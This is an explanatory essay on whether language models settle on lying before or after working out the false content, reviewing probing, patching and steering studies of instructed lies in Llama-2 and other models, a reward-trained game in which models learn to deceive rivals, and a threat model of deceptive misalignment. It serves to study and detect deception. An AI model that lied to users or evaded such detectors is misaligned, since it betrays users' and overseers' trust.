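# Whether a language model decides to lie before or after it works out the lie, and what yes-no lies can tell us about complex deception

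## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, by computing which piece is likely to come next. It sometimes writes something false because it never learned the right answer. It can also write something false while it has the right answer available, which researchers call a lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used a very simple example. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to lie, and asked it for the capital of Australia. Suppose a model answers Canberra when simply asked the question, but Sydney when told to lie.

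For that word to come out, something had to determine both that the answer would be false and that it would be Sydney rather than Melbourne or Perth. People often decide these separately. Someone may decide to lie about where he was last night and then look for an alibi, or he may already have a good story and give in to the temptation to use it. Whether a language model also goes through two steps, and in which order, is an open question.

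The question comes from a comment on a blog post, *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (Dearnaley, 2023), published on 18 December 2023 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. The post proposed finding the parts of a model that are active when it imitates human deceit, then watching those parts while developers train the model into an assistant. A reader commented, pointing to an experiment on Llama-2, an older Meta model, from *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023). A reply compares the result with what "I had proposed", so it is evidently Dearnaley's own. He noted that the experiment placed lying earlier in the network than he had expected. His one doubt was "whether the lie is created before (at an earlier layer then) the decision" to voice it, or only afterwards. He also wondered whether the experiment had found one of those steps or both.

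His last remark raises a difficulty. The Llama-2 experiment used statements that the model had to call true or false, and he wrote that assembling the lie seems trivial for such questions: "it's just a NOT gate". A NOT gate is a digital circuit element that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Once a model has the true answer and is going to lie, it has only one possible lie, so it doesn't need to make anything up.

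### Lie, decision and construction

Here, a lie is an assertion that the model's own internal states represent as false, so a false statement made from ignorance doesn't count. Most people would want an everyday definition of lying to include the wish to make somebody believe the falsehood. This definition leaves that out because, as Smith and Chughtai (2025) explain, researchers have few examples of strategic deception that they can be confident are genuine. Strategic deception means misleading someone to reach a goal, whether by false statements, omissions or misleading truths. Some researchers have therefore turned to the broader category of statements that the model itself believes to be false.

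Telling a lie from an error requires evidence of what the model would have answered without a reason to lie. A procedure on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gets the model to state a belief in a neutral setting, then puts it under pressure with a role-play or a threat and checks whether the second answer contradicts the first. A follow-up challenge ("Are you sure?") tests whether the model sticks to the false answer. Huan and colleagues make a similar comparison using probabilities. They define the rate of hallucination, or unintended falsehood, as the probability of a wrong answer to a plain question, and the rate of lying as the probability of a wrong answer when the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. The lying rate will include some plain mistakes, so for one of their main experiments they kept only questions with a hallucination rate under 10% and a lying rate over 90%.

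The lie in the Australia example is an instructed lie because the prompt includes an explicit instruction to lie. A spontaneous lie is uninstructed, and the model tells it because the situation rewards lying. Anthropic has described a setting that at least comes close to spontaneous lying, in which its model Claude gives incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user means harm.

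The decision is whatever internal state or step settles that the output will be false rather than true. The term doesn't imply that the model deliberates, let alone that it has experiences. Construction is working out the particular false content. The difference shows if we imagine changing only one of them in a model that lies by naming Sydney as Australia's capital. Changing the decision would make it answer Canberra, while changing the construction could make it answer Melbourne, which is still a lie. When the model can only answer true or false, there is just one false answer, so changing the construction can't produce a different lie.

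Some lies need much more construction than others. To lie about the capital of Australia, a model has to pick a wrong city. When Dearnaley asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower, it put the tower in the heart of Antarctica, surrounded by icy landscapes and penguins. That's a poor lie, but the model could not have produced those details just by reversing a yes-no answer.

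Some definitions of lying settle the question of order in advance. *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, holds that a model can be said to lie only if its early internal representation points to one answer and later ones shift away from it. Under that definition, the truth comes before the falsehood in every lie, whatever the experiments find. The definition above doesn't require this order, because a model could in principle work toward a false answer from the start and still represent it as false.

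### From text to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each token position has its own vector, which the model updates as it computes and which researchers call the residual stream. In the Llama-2 model that Campbell and colleagues studied, each vector has 8,192 numbers.

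The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a model of that size. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Written out for the token at position i and layer l, the rule that Huan and colleagues give is

h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

where h is the residual stream, a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. The attention part consists of many attention heads (64 per layer in the Llama-2 model), and each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. This is how the position where the answer is due can take in the words "lie" and "Australia" from further back. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time and transforms what has arrived there.

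After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, say "Sydney", adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

Within a single run, information can therefore travel only upward through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. What the model works out at layer 40 on one token can affect layer 41 and above on later tokens, but not layer 20 on any of them. It can reach those lower layers only through the output, because each token the model writes is fed back in at the first layer.

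### What the instruments can and cannot show

The most common way to read a residual stream is with a linear probe. Researchers collect activations, the numbers at a chosen layer and position, from many runs. They label each run, for instance by whether the statement in the prompt was true, and fit a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability. If the classifier does well on new runs, the label can be read from the activations.

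The model may not use the information that a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a representation can hold information that is left over from an earlier stage and never used in later computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening in the model.

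The gap between what probes can read and what a model uses turns up in actual models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count very accurately from the positions that showed the objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps at those positions flipped the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) comes closer to lying, since it studies models that answer "True" or "False". It splits the activations just before the answer into many features, then ranks them once by how much a probe relies on them and once by how strongly a small change in them would shift the model between the two answers. Many of the features the probe relied on seemed to reflect the model's state without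 driving what it did.

A false output is not necessarily a lie, even if a probe can find the true answer inside the model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model picked the wrong one of several candidate values. In one setting, a probe on the last layer still recovered the correct value in 74% of these failures, 37 times the rate of chance. This would not normally count as lying, because the model had the correct value but failed to use it. So "represents as false" in the definition of a lie has to mean something stronger than "contains the true answer somewhere". It is hard to say how much stronger, and most experiments avoid the problem by checking behaviour, as in the procedures above.

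Activation patching is the standard way to test what an activation does. The researcher runs the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, then copies an activation from the honest run into the same place in the lying run and lets the model continue. If the lie turns into the truth, the activation at that place affects the outcome. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* warns that patching finds the tokens with influence but doesn't show whether they carry the information itself or only pass on some intermediate signal. In the Australia example, a patch that turns Sydney into Canberra may have removed the decision to lie, or it may just as well have copied the finished answer "Canberra" from the honest run, which would show nothing about a decision.

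Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. Huan and colleagues use it to search for the components whose removal does most to restore the true answer. A damaged model may also refuse to answer or produce gibberish, so a drop in lying doesn't always mean the model has returned to telling the truth. To account for this, they grade each answer, giving 9 points for a convincing lie, 6 for a less convincing one, 3 for gibberish and none for the truth. Even when the model does tell the truth after ablation, the removed component may have made the decision to lie, or it may only have passed along the word "lie" from the prompt.

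To steer a model, researchers derive a single direction v from the average difference between its activations under lying prompts and under honest ones. They add a multiple of v to the residual stream as the model runs (h becomes h + λv, where λ sets the strength). If the model then lies more often or less often, adding v is sufficient to change its behaviour, but this doesn't show whether the model uses v when it isn't being steered. The two sets of prompts also differ in everything that goes with being told to lie, so v may mix the decision to lie with parts of the lie's construction.

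The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, multiplies it by the unembedding (the model's last step) as though no layers remained, and shows which word scores highest. *An information-theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, another LessWrong post, does this at the word "is", just before the model completes a sentence with "Paris" or "Rome". When Huan and colleagues applied the lens to the Australia prompt, both "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in intermediate layers before the answer. They concede that the intermediate states are not optimised for prediction, so an early reading may be inaccurate, and a word that doesn't appear may still be present in a form the lens can't decode.

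The lens also has a bias that is important for the question of order, because it can only show words. It can show the construction of a lie such as "Sydney", but a decision to answer falsely need not resemble any word in the vocabulary. A probe trained to separate honest runs from lying ones has the opposite bias. If researchers use a lens to time the construction and a probe to time the decision, the measured gap partly reflects the difference between the instruments.

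### Three senses of "before"

In his comment, Dearnaley meant an earlier layer, which is the most natural sense for a one-word answer. The question is then whether, at the position where the answer is due, the model's decision to answer falsely appears in an earlier layer than its preference for "Sydney".

"Before" can also mean an earlier token position. The model processes the instruction to lie several tokens before it has to answer, and something that settles whether it will lie could already be in place there. Order by position can differ from order by layer. Suppose the decision forms at layer 30 on the last word of the question, and "Sydney" becomes the leading answer at layer 20 on the token where the answer begins. The decision then comes first by position but second by layer. Coming first doesn't establish that the decision caused the content of the lie. Information can't move from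 a later layer to an earlier one, so this decision couldn't have put "Sydney" in the lead at layer 20, though it could have helped keep it there from layer 31 on.

The third sense is the order of sentences in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traces in which models instructed to lie on multiple-choice questions often identified the correct option, ruled it out, and then searched among the wrong ones. Gemma, an open model from Google, once went through three false options and chose the one it rated "the strongest philosophical lie". The written order is clear in these traces, with the truth first, then the commitment to avoid it, then the lie. But the commitment came from the prompt, which told the model to play a liar. The written order also needn't match the order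 inside the network, since the layers may already have favoured a particular wrong option when they produced the sentence ruling out the correct one.

Timing is also hard to establish in the first two senses. The earliest layer at which a probe succeeds is only where that probe can first read the information. The information may have been present in earlier layers in a form too complicated for a linear classifier, and the model may use it only much later, or never.

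### The competing views, and what hangs on them

On one view, the model first works out the possible answers, including false ones, and chooses among them at the end. On another, it first decides to answer falsely and then works out the lie. On a third, there may be no single moment of decision. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives some support to the third view by arguing that, before building a detector, researchers must work out how intentional descriptions such as deception relate to algorithmic descriptions of what a network computes.

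The order matters for catching a lie before the model tells it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a three-stage danger in which a model becomes deceptively misaligned, deceives its evaluators, and then does harm once it is in use. A detector that works during evaluation would stop this at the second stage. If the intention comes first, such a detector could flag the lie before any false content exists, perhaps while the model is still reading the question. If the choice comes last, there may be very little to detect until just before the answer, and a detector that looks for false content will also flag an honest model that considers Sydney as an answer and rejects it. If the lie takes shape gradually, a reading at one layer and one token won't be enough, and a detector would have to follow the computation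 across multiple layers or tokens.

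## What true-false experiments show, and why they cannot give the order

In 2023, Campbell and colleagues presented the experiment that prompted Dearnaley's question at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They wanted to find the layers and attention heads that matter when Llama-2-70b-chat, the largest chat model of its family, calls a true statement false because the prompt instructs it to lie. Far stronger models have since replaced that one, but the experiment is still worth examining because its results are unusually specific and later studies of instructed lying have kept its basic design.

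### Getting a one-word lie

To make sure that wrong answers would be lies and not errors, Campbell and colleagues used a smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, to filter true-false statements on six topics from an existing dataset. They kept a statement only if the smaller model, under an honest prompt, gave the correct word with a probability above 0.85. They assumed that the 70-billion-parameter model would know whatever the 7-billion-parameter model knew.

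Getting the large model to lie took some work. Each prompt had a system prompt calling for honesty or lies, a question from the user, and usually the first words of the reply, which the researchers wrote. One system prompt described the model as lying and deceitful and told it to give the opposite of the correct answer. Others told it to answer "in a lying manner" or "in a deceptive manner". Without the prewritten opening, a lying model's first token was too often "False", whatever the statement, because the model tended to put filler before "True" ("That's simple! Of course the statement is true..."). After an opening such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", the model's next word had to be the verdict, which removed most of the bias.

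With the best honest prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time, and with the best lying prompts, often less than 5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 5% shows that the wrong answers depended on information about the truth. The researchers also scored true and false statements separately, so that a model that says "False" to everything wouldn't be mistaken for one that lies some of the time.

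The same prompts worked poorly on the two smaller Llama-2 chat models. Newer models also vary in how reliably they follow instructions to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told seven models to assess statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 10% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% and Mistral-7B 92%. A score of 60% is hard to interpret, since the model may be lying on some statements and answering as usual on others.

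### The reversal around layer 23

To trace information about a statement's truth through the network, Campbell and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true. Each probe used the output of one attention head, a vector of 128 numbers, at the last token before the answer. They trained one set of probes on honest runs and another on lying runs, then tested each set on the other kind of run.

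In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracies up to 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell, to as low as 10%. The weights of the two sets of probes, which had been similar, now pointed in nearly opposite directions. With two classes, 10% accuracy is as informative as 90%, because the probe still separates true statements from false ones but reverses the labels. The researchers suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23.

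*Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* found a similar reversal without using probes. It plots the activations of 15 models along the few directions in which they vary most, and describes three stages. In Llama-2-7b-chat, honest and lying runs form separate clusters at layers 8 to 9, and true and false statements separate at layers 13 to 14. The line from the average true statement to the average false one then rotates in the lying runs, and by about layer 19 it points the opposite way from the same line in the honest runs. Qwen-1.8b-chat, a small model that never lied under this prompt, showed the first two stages, but the honest and lying lines stayed nearly parallel up to the last layer.

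The post takes this to mean that the model works out the correct answer first and then inverts it. The same data could also suggest that the model decides to lie first, since the difference between honest and lying runs appears about five layers before the difference between true and false. But the two system prompts differ only in one word ("honest" or "lying"), so the earlier difference may reflect the decision to lie or only the instruction being passed to wherever the model makes that decision.

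### What patching adds

Campbell and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the information that the probes detect. They copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time, over the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. This matches the probe results on where the important processing happens, as does a third experiment. When the researchers erased linear information about truth from five layers at a time, they disturbed the answers most at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29.

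The researchers then looked for the heads responsible among the 320 in those five layers. For each head, they patched the other 319 and checked whether accuracy fell, using 50 scientific facts and a single pair of prompts. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy in only 46 cases. Patching just these 46 heads, 0.9% of those in the network, brought accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%, which was better than patching all 320. Some of the other heads may push the model away from the correct answer, or patching so many may add noise.

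On other topics the same 46 heads did less well:

| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |

On inventions and chemical elements, the patched model was still wrong more often than right. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt and the opening of the reply. When the prompt told the model to answer "in a lying manner" and the reply had a different opening, patching restored accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. When the prompt told it to answer "in an inaccurate manner", accuracy on the scientific facts after patching was 74% with that same opening, but only 44% with the "easy one" opening.

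Patching in the other direction, from lying runs into honest ones, is more informative because the effect depended on which prompt had produced the lies. With the prompt that the researchers used to select the heads, patching cut the honest model's accuracy on companies from 98.4% to 9.3%. With an instruction to answer "in a deceptive manner", accuracy on companies stayed at 95.3% after patching, even though that instruction on its own had made the model lie almost every time. If the 46 heads carried a general decision to lie, copying their activations from any lying run should make an honest model lie. They probably carry something more specific to the prompt, or only part of what a lie requires.

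The result also depends on which token positions are patched. On the scientific facts, the patched model's accuracy was 83.0% when the last 25 positions were patched, 70.4% with the last 15, 35.2% with the last 10 or the last 5, and 8.8% with the final position alone. The probes had shown the reversal at that final position, yet patching the heads there hardly changed the answer. Much of what makes the answer false must therefore already be present at earlier tokens and be carried from them to the last position. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model either evaluates the statement or processes the instruction to lie at those earlier tokens, but their data don't show which.

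They also measured how much the attention in each layer directly favours one answer word over the other. There was almost no effect before layer 40, a little between 40 and 45, and most of it came from layers 45 to 75. More than 15 layers therefore separate the reversal from the first substantial direct effect favouring "True" or "False". For this model and these prompts, that is evidence against the idea that the network has the honest word ready and swaps it just before answering, though the change may well come later in other settings.

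### A failed instruction to swap the words

One of the prompts that Campbell and colleagues classed as lying prompts, reported in their appendix, doesn't mention lying. Its instructions were to complete the task competently and to output "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true. This rule is a NOT gate, and it gives each statement the same answer that lying every time would.

The model mostly didn't follow the swap prompt. Its answers on the scientific facts, with the "easy one" opening, were still correct 81.1% of the time. With the same facts and opening, most of the instructions to lie brought accuracy to 5% or less. With other topics and openings, accuracy under the swap prompt ranged from 45.7% to 99.2%.

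The model could lie but could not reliably swap the words, which is not enough to conclude that lying is something other than negation for it. The swap is an awkward instruction, and the prewritten opening, "The statement is definitely...", calls for a plain claim about the statement rather than a code word. But the failure left the researchers without a useful control. If the model had swapped the words reliably, they could have compared two runs with the same false-looking output, one from a lie and one from a harmless convention, and looked for what only the lie contained. Without that comparison, they could not separate an intention to deceive from the mere production of the other word. They acknowledge that the reversal could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, or something more general, such as a representation of the answer tokens.

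### With two answers, the lie is the truth with its sign changed

A better control would have helped to separate intent from answer words, but it wouldn't have settled whether the lie comes before the decision, because the problem is in the questions themselves. The following argument spells out Dearnaley's remark about the NOT gate and doesn't appear in any of the papers discussed here.

Let t be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Let d be 1 if the model is going to lie and 0 if it isn't. An honest model outputs t and a lying model outputs the opposite, so the output is t XOR d, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

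| Statement (t) | Decision (d) | The only possible lie (NOT t) | Output (t XOR d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true (1) | honest (0) | "False" (0) | "True" (1) |
| true (1) | lie (1) | "False" (0) | "False" (0) |
| false (0) | honest (0) | "True" (1) | "False" (0) |
| false (0) | lie (1) | "True" (1) | "True" (1) |

The third column is the reverse of the first in every row, whatever the decision. A linear probe for the truth computes a score s from the activations and converts it into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the statement is true. Since 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s), changing the sign of s turns the probe into one for the lie, with the same accuracy. More complicated probes have the same problem, because anything that determines t also determines NOT t.

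The first layer where a probe can read the truth is therefore always the first layer where it can read the lie. Suppose an experiment finds the truth at layer 15 and the decision at layer 20. A probe could then read the lie before the decision, but it could do the same in a run where the model is honest. The experiment can't distinguish a model that prepares lies in advance from one that doesn't, so it can't test whether the lie came before the decision.

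True-false experiments can still date something else, namely when the network combines the truth with the decision. Suppose the activations contained only t and d, each along its own direction. A linear probe for the output would compute w₁t + w₂d + b and would need a positive result exactly when the output is "True". Going through the four cases, this requires

b < 0,  w₁ + b > 0,  w₂ + b > 0,  w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

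Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction. So if a linear probe reads the output correctly across honest and lying runs together, the activations must contain a further feature that already combines t and d. The reversal in Llama-2 looks like an example of this. After layer 23, a direction that carried t in earlier layers still carries t in honest runs but carries NOT t in lying runs, which is t XOR d.

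The ambiguity affects how Long and colleagues interpret their results. They fitted a separate probe for each kind of prompt to predict the answer that the prompt called for. In the curated datasets, accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. From this they conclude that the model encodes its final decision fairly early. They also infer that it preserves the facts and lies by changing which word it selects at a late stage, though they note that probes can't prove this causally. But under the lying prompt, the instructed answer is the reverse of the truth for every statement, so a probe for one also predicts the other if you flip its output. The same accuracy curve therefore can't show both that the facts survive and that the decision has been made.

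### Two circuits with the same behaviour

The two main views about order correspond to two simple circuits. In the first, the network prepares both answers and then selects:

1. Work out the honest answer, t, and the lie, NOT t.
2. Consult the decision d and let one of them through: output = (t AND NOT d) OR (NOT t AND d).

In the second, the network decides and then negates:

1. Settle the decision d.
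2. If d = 0, pass on t. If d = 1, turn t into NOT t and pass that on.

The expression in the first circuit is XOR written out, so the two circuits give the same output for every statement and every decision. Only the first computes the lie before it uses the decision.

No probe of the activations can distinguish a model that stores both the true answer and the prepared lie from one that stores only the true answer. Suppose the first circuit stores the true answer, t, along a direction u and the lie, 1 − t, along another direction v. The activation then contains t·u + (1 − t)·v, which equals v + t·(u − v). This is a constant plus the truth along the single direction u − v, and a model using the second circuit could store the truth in exactly the same form.

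Interventions can distinguish the two circuits somewhat better. Removing the prepared lie from the first might leave the lying model giving the same answer every time, while removing the negation from the second would make it tell the truth. But a component carrying NOT t is an inverted copy of the truth, and whether to call that a lie prepared in advance is a question of terminology.

Experimental evidence also suggests that interventions don't always single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly. The networks were small enough to check every possible explanation by computer. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between runs and seeing whether the output changed as it should under each algorithm. Both algorithms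 passed with a perfect score in the same network, each at several places. Many sub-networks could also reproduce the XOR behaviour on their own.

These networks are much smaller than a language model, and nobody knows how well the result applies to larger ones. Méloux and colleagues add that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is only to predict or control what a network does. But it is necessary for determining which of two steps comes first, because the competing explanations differ precisely in the order of the steps.

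### Telling the truth apart from the coming answer

A related confusion can be resolved. A probe fitted only on honest runs may have learned to detect either the truth or the model's answer, because the two are the same in those runs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the other one. Some models learned this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and a penalty of 1 for deceiving an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. Others were only told in the prompt to deceive rivals.

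In conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the answer that the game prescribes. A truth probe fitted on these conversations is therefore identical to a probe fitted to the prescribed answer, because the labels are the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on conversations with rivals shows which of the two it detects, because there the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth.

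The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is almost perfectly upside down. For the truth label, the positive cases are the rival trials where the bit is 1. For the prescribed answer, they are the trials where the bit is 0. The probe's scores are the same in both calculations, so

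AUROC (truth) = P(score at bit 1 > score at bit 0) + ½ P(tie)
AUROC (prescribed answer) = P(score at bit 0 > score at bit 1) + ½ P(tie)

and the two add up to exactly one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has one of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, and no experiment is needed to establish that.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B after reward training had taught it to deceive the rival on every trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth over three training runs. Jayabahu then fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, with truth labels for both, so that the truth and the prescribed answer no longer always matched. On the same held-out activations, this mixed probe scored 1.000 from layer 4 through the last layer. The first probe's score alone could therefore mislead a reader into concluding that training had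 taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it.

The truth in this game is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. By the derivation above, a linear probe can't obtain it from those two features alone, so the activations must contain information about the true bit in some other form. But the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the bit is still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

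The game also separates the answer from the word that expresses it. Each trial's prompt sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model must reply with the letter. A probe that only detects the upcoming letter therefore gives no information about the bit. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments, "True" and "False" always had their ordinary meanings, which is one reason they couldn't rule out answer tokens as the source of their reversal.

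The Llama-2 result is still convincing for the early layers, even allowing for aliasing. In a lying run the truth and the answer are opposites, so a probe fitted on honest runs that still gets 90% right on lying runs is following the truth and not the answer. The result for the later layers is less clear. An accuracy of 10% shows that the honest probe now follows something that agrees with the coming answer, but not that the network has overwritten the truth. A mixed probe might have found the truth alongside the answer in layer 60, though this is conjecture, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains any earlier published result.

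Probes fitted on honest conversations with allies do not always reverse on conversations with rivals. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained with the same rewards, learned to tell every rival the same bit, which was false about half the time by coincidence. Their ally-fitted probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. A separate test with an instructed Llama-3.1-8B compared two probes, one fitted on one version of the prompt and the other on a differently worded version. Both scored perfectly on ally conversations under the first version, but on the same rival trials the first probe scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A reversal can therefore depend on how the researcher fits the probe as well as on what happens in the model.

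The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that finds the bit in the last layer may be detecting a leftover copy of the input rather than something the model worked out or believes. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit, for instance from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting a copied token. But in one replication the model deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time. All three attempts to teach the inferred version by reinforcement learning failed.

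Steering experiments give another reason for caution, because a probe can read the truth perfectly at a layer where changing the activations along its direction does almost nothing. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. In an instructed Gemma model at layer 32, the direction from the ally-fitted probe had a much stronger effect on the answers, even though that probe was much worse at reading the truth.

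### A third possible answer

Mixed fitting can separate the truth from the prescribed answer because the two agree on some trials and disagree on others. In a true-false question, however, the lie is the opposite of the truth on every trial, whether the model is answering an ally or a rival and whichever letters stand for the answers, so more data or a better probe won't separate them.

In a true-false experiment, knowing the true answer also tells you the false one, so a probe for the lie can't be separated from a probe for the truth. With k possible answers, knowing the true one leaves k − 1 candidates for the lie and at most log₂(k − 1) bits of uncertainty, which is zero for two answers, one bit for three and about 1.6 bits for four. For example, knowing that the capital of Australia is Canberra doesn't tell you whether a given lie will be Sydney or Melbourne. With three or more answers,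 a probe for the particular lie can therefore succeed or fail independently of a probe for the truth. If the model prepares its answers and then selects one, "Sydney" should be readable as the candidate lie before the decision, and perhaps in honest runs as well. If it decides to lie first, nothing should single out Sydney as the lie until it has decided.

Allowing more than two answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a model always lies by choosing the next option on a list, the lie is still a function of the truth. A wrong answer may also be active in an honest run. For example, a question about Australia's capital would probably activate "Sydney" to some degree, because it is the country's best-known city. An experiment on order has to be designed to deal with both problems.

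True-false experiments sometimes produce these richer lies, but only after the part that researchers have analysed. In *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, the models could keep writing after their one-word verdict. Three of them answered "FALSE" to the statement that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old, then gave different ages. Llama-2-7b-chat said 10,000 years, Yi-1.5-34b-chat said about 6,000, and Llama-3-70b said 372, adding that time-travelling aliens had created the planet to store their disco records. The post analyses only activations from before the verdict, and tests them only for honesty and truth, so nobody knows whether the network already represented the number 372 when Llama-3-70b wrote "FALSE".

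## The view that the choice comes last, after the answers are worked out

One of the two circuits for true-false lies prepares both answers and then picks one. On this view, the model does the same for questions with many possible answers. When asked for the capital of Australia, it first recalls Canberra, and perhaps Sydney as well, whether or not it is going to lie. A later step determines which one it says, so the lie is already a candidate before the model decides to tell it.

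The best argument for this view is economy. A model trained on human writing has to predict what honest people say and what liars say, often about the same facts. It would be wasteful to learn those facts twice, and cheaper to recall them once and let the two cases part ways near the end. A liar also has a use for the truth, since without it he might say something true by accident. (That second reason is weaker for open questions. Almost any Australian city is a wrong answer, so a model could say Sydney without ever working out Canberra.)

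If this view is right, researchers should find the true answer partway through runs that end in a falsehood, and disabling something late in the network should restore it. The particular false answer should also appear before anything marks the run as a lie. There is decent evidence for the first two predictions, at least in some models, but hardly any for the third.

### A hypothesis without a source

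Dearnaley's post contains a version of this view. He wrote that the first layers work out what the context means, the next ones work out what to say, and the last ones turn that back into tokens. In his account, the middle layers work out the relevant facts first, then how to "slant/color" them for the context. He expected most of the machinery for deceit to be in the slanting layers, near or after the midpoint of the network, but the reversal in Llama-2 came well before that.

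When a reader asked how anyone knew this, Dearnaley replied that he had met these ideas as hypotheses in one or more papers that year, or had pieced them together from several, but he couldn't remember where and hadn't found the source while writing. The closest match he could offer was *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper. The passage he quoted describes early layers that turn tokens into concepts, middle layers that work with abstractions and late layers that turn concepts back into tokens, and it calls all of this "very preliminary". The passage doesn't mention facts coming before slant. He thought that idea came from one of the year's papers on lie detection, latent knowledge or bias, but he didn't name one.

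Later work supports the first and last stages of the scheme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, by breaking its activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features near the beginning and end of the network tended to be specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared by several.

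But the same study shows why late wording doesn't imply a late choice. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, features in the first few layers already encoded the language of the text. Replacing them with another language's features changed the language of the answer. So the model had the information to choose the language long before it put the answer into words. A decision to lie could also be in place early, even if its effect on the words appears only near the end.

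Even if the slanting comes after the facts, it could happen in two ways. The model might choose between finished answers, or it might turn the true answer into a false one. Dearnaley seems to have leaned toward the first. Commenting on a paper about how models process stories, he noted that by the midpoint the model had analysed both the objective viewpoint and the protagonist's, and he presumed that it would then decide which mattered for the next token.

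### Wrong examples and the heads that copy them

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found models that had the right answer midway through processing and then gave the wrong one, though no one had told them to lie. They gave each model up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently swapped between classes in another, so that, for example, every vegetable was labeled "sport". The models tended to continue the pattern. With 40 false examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 correct ones.

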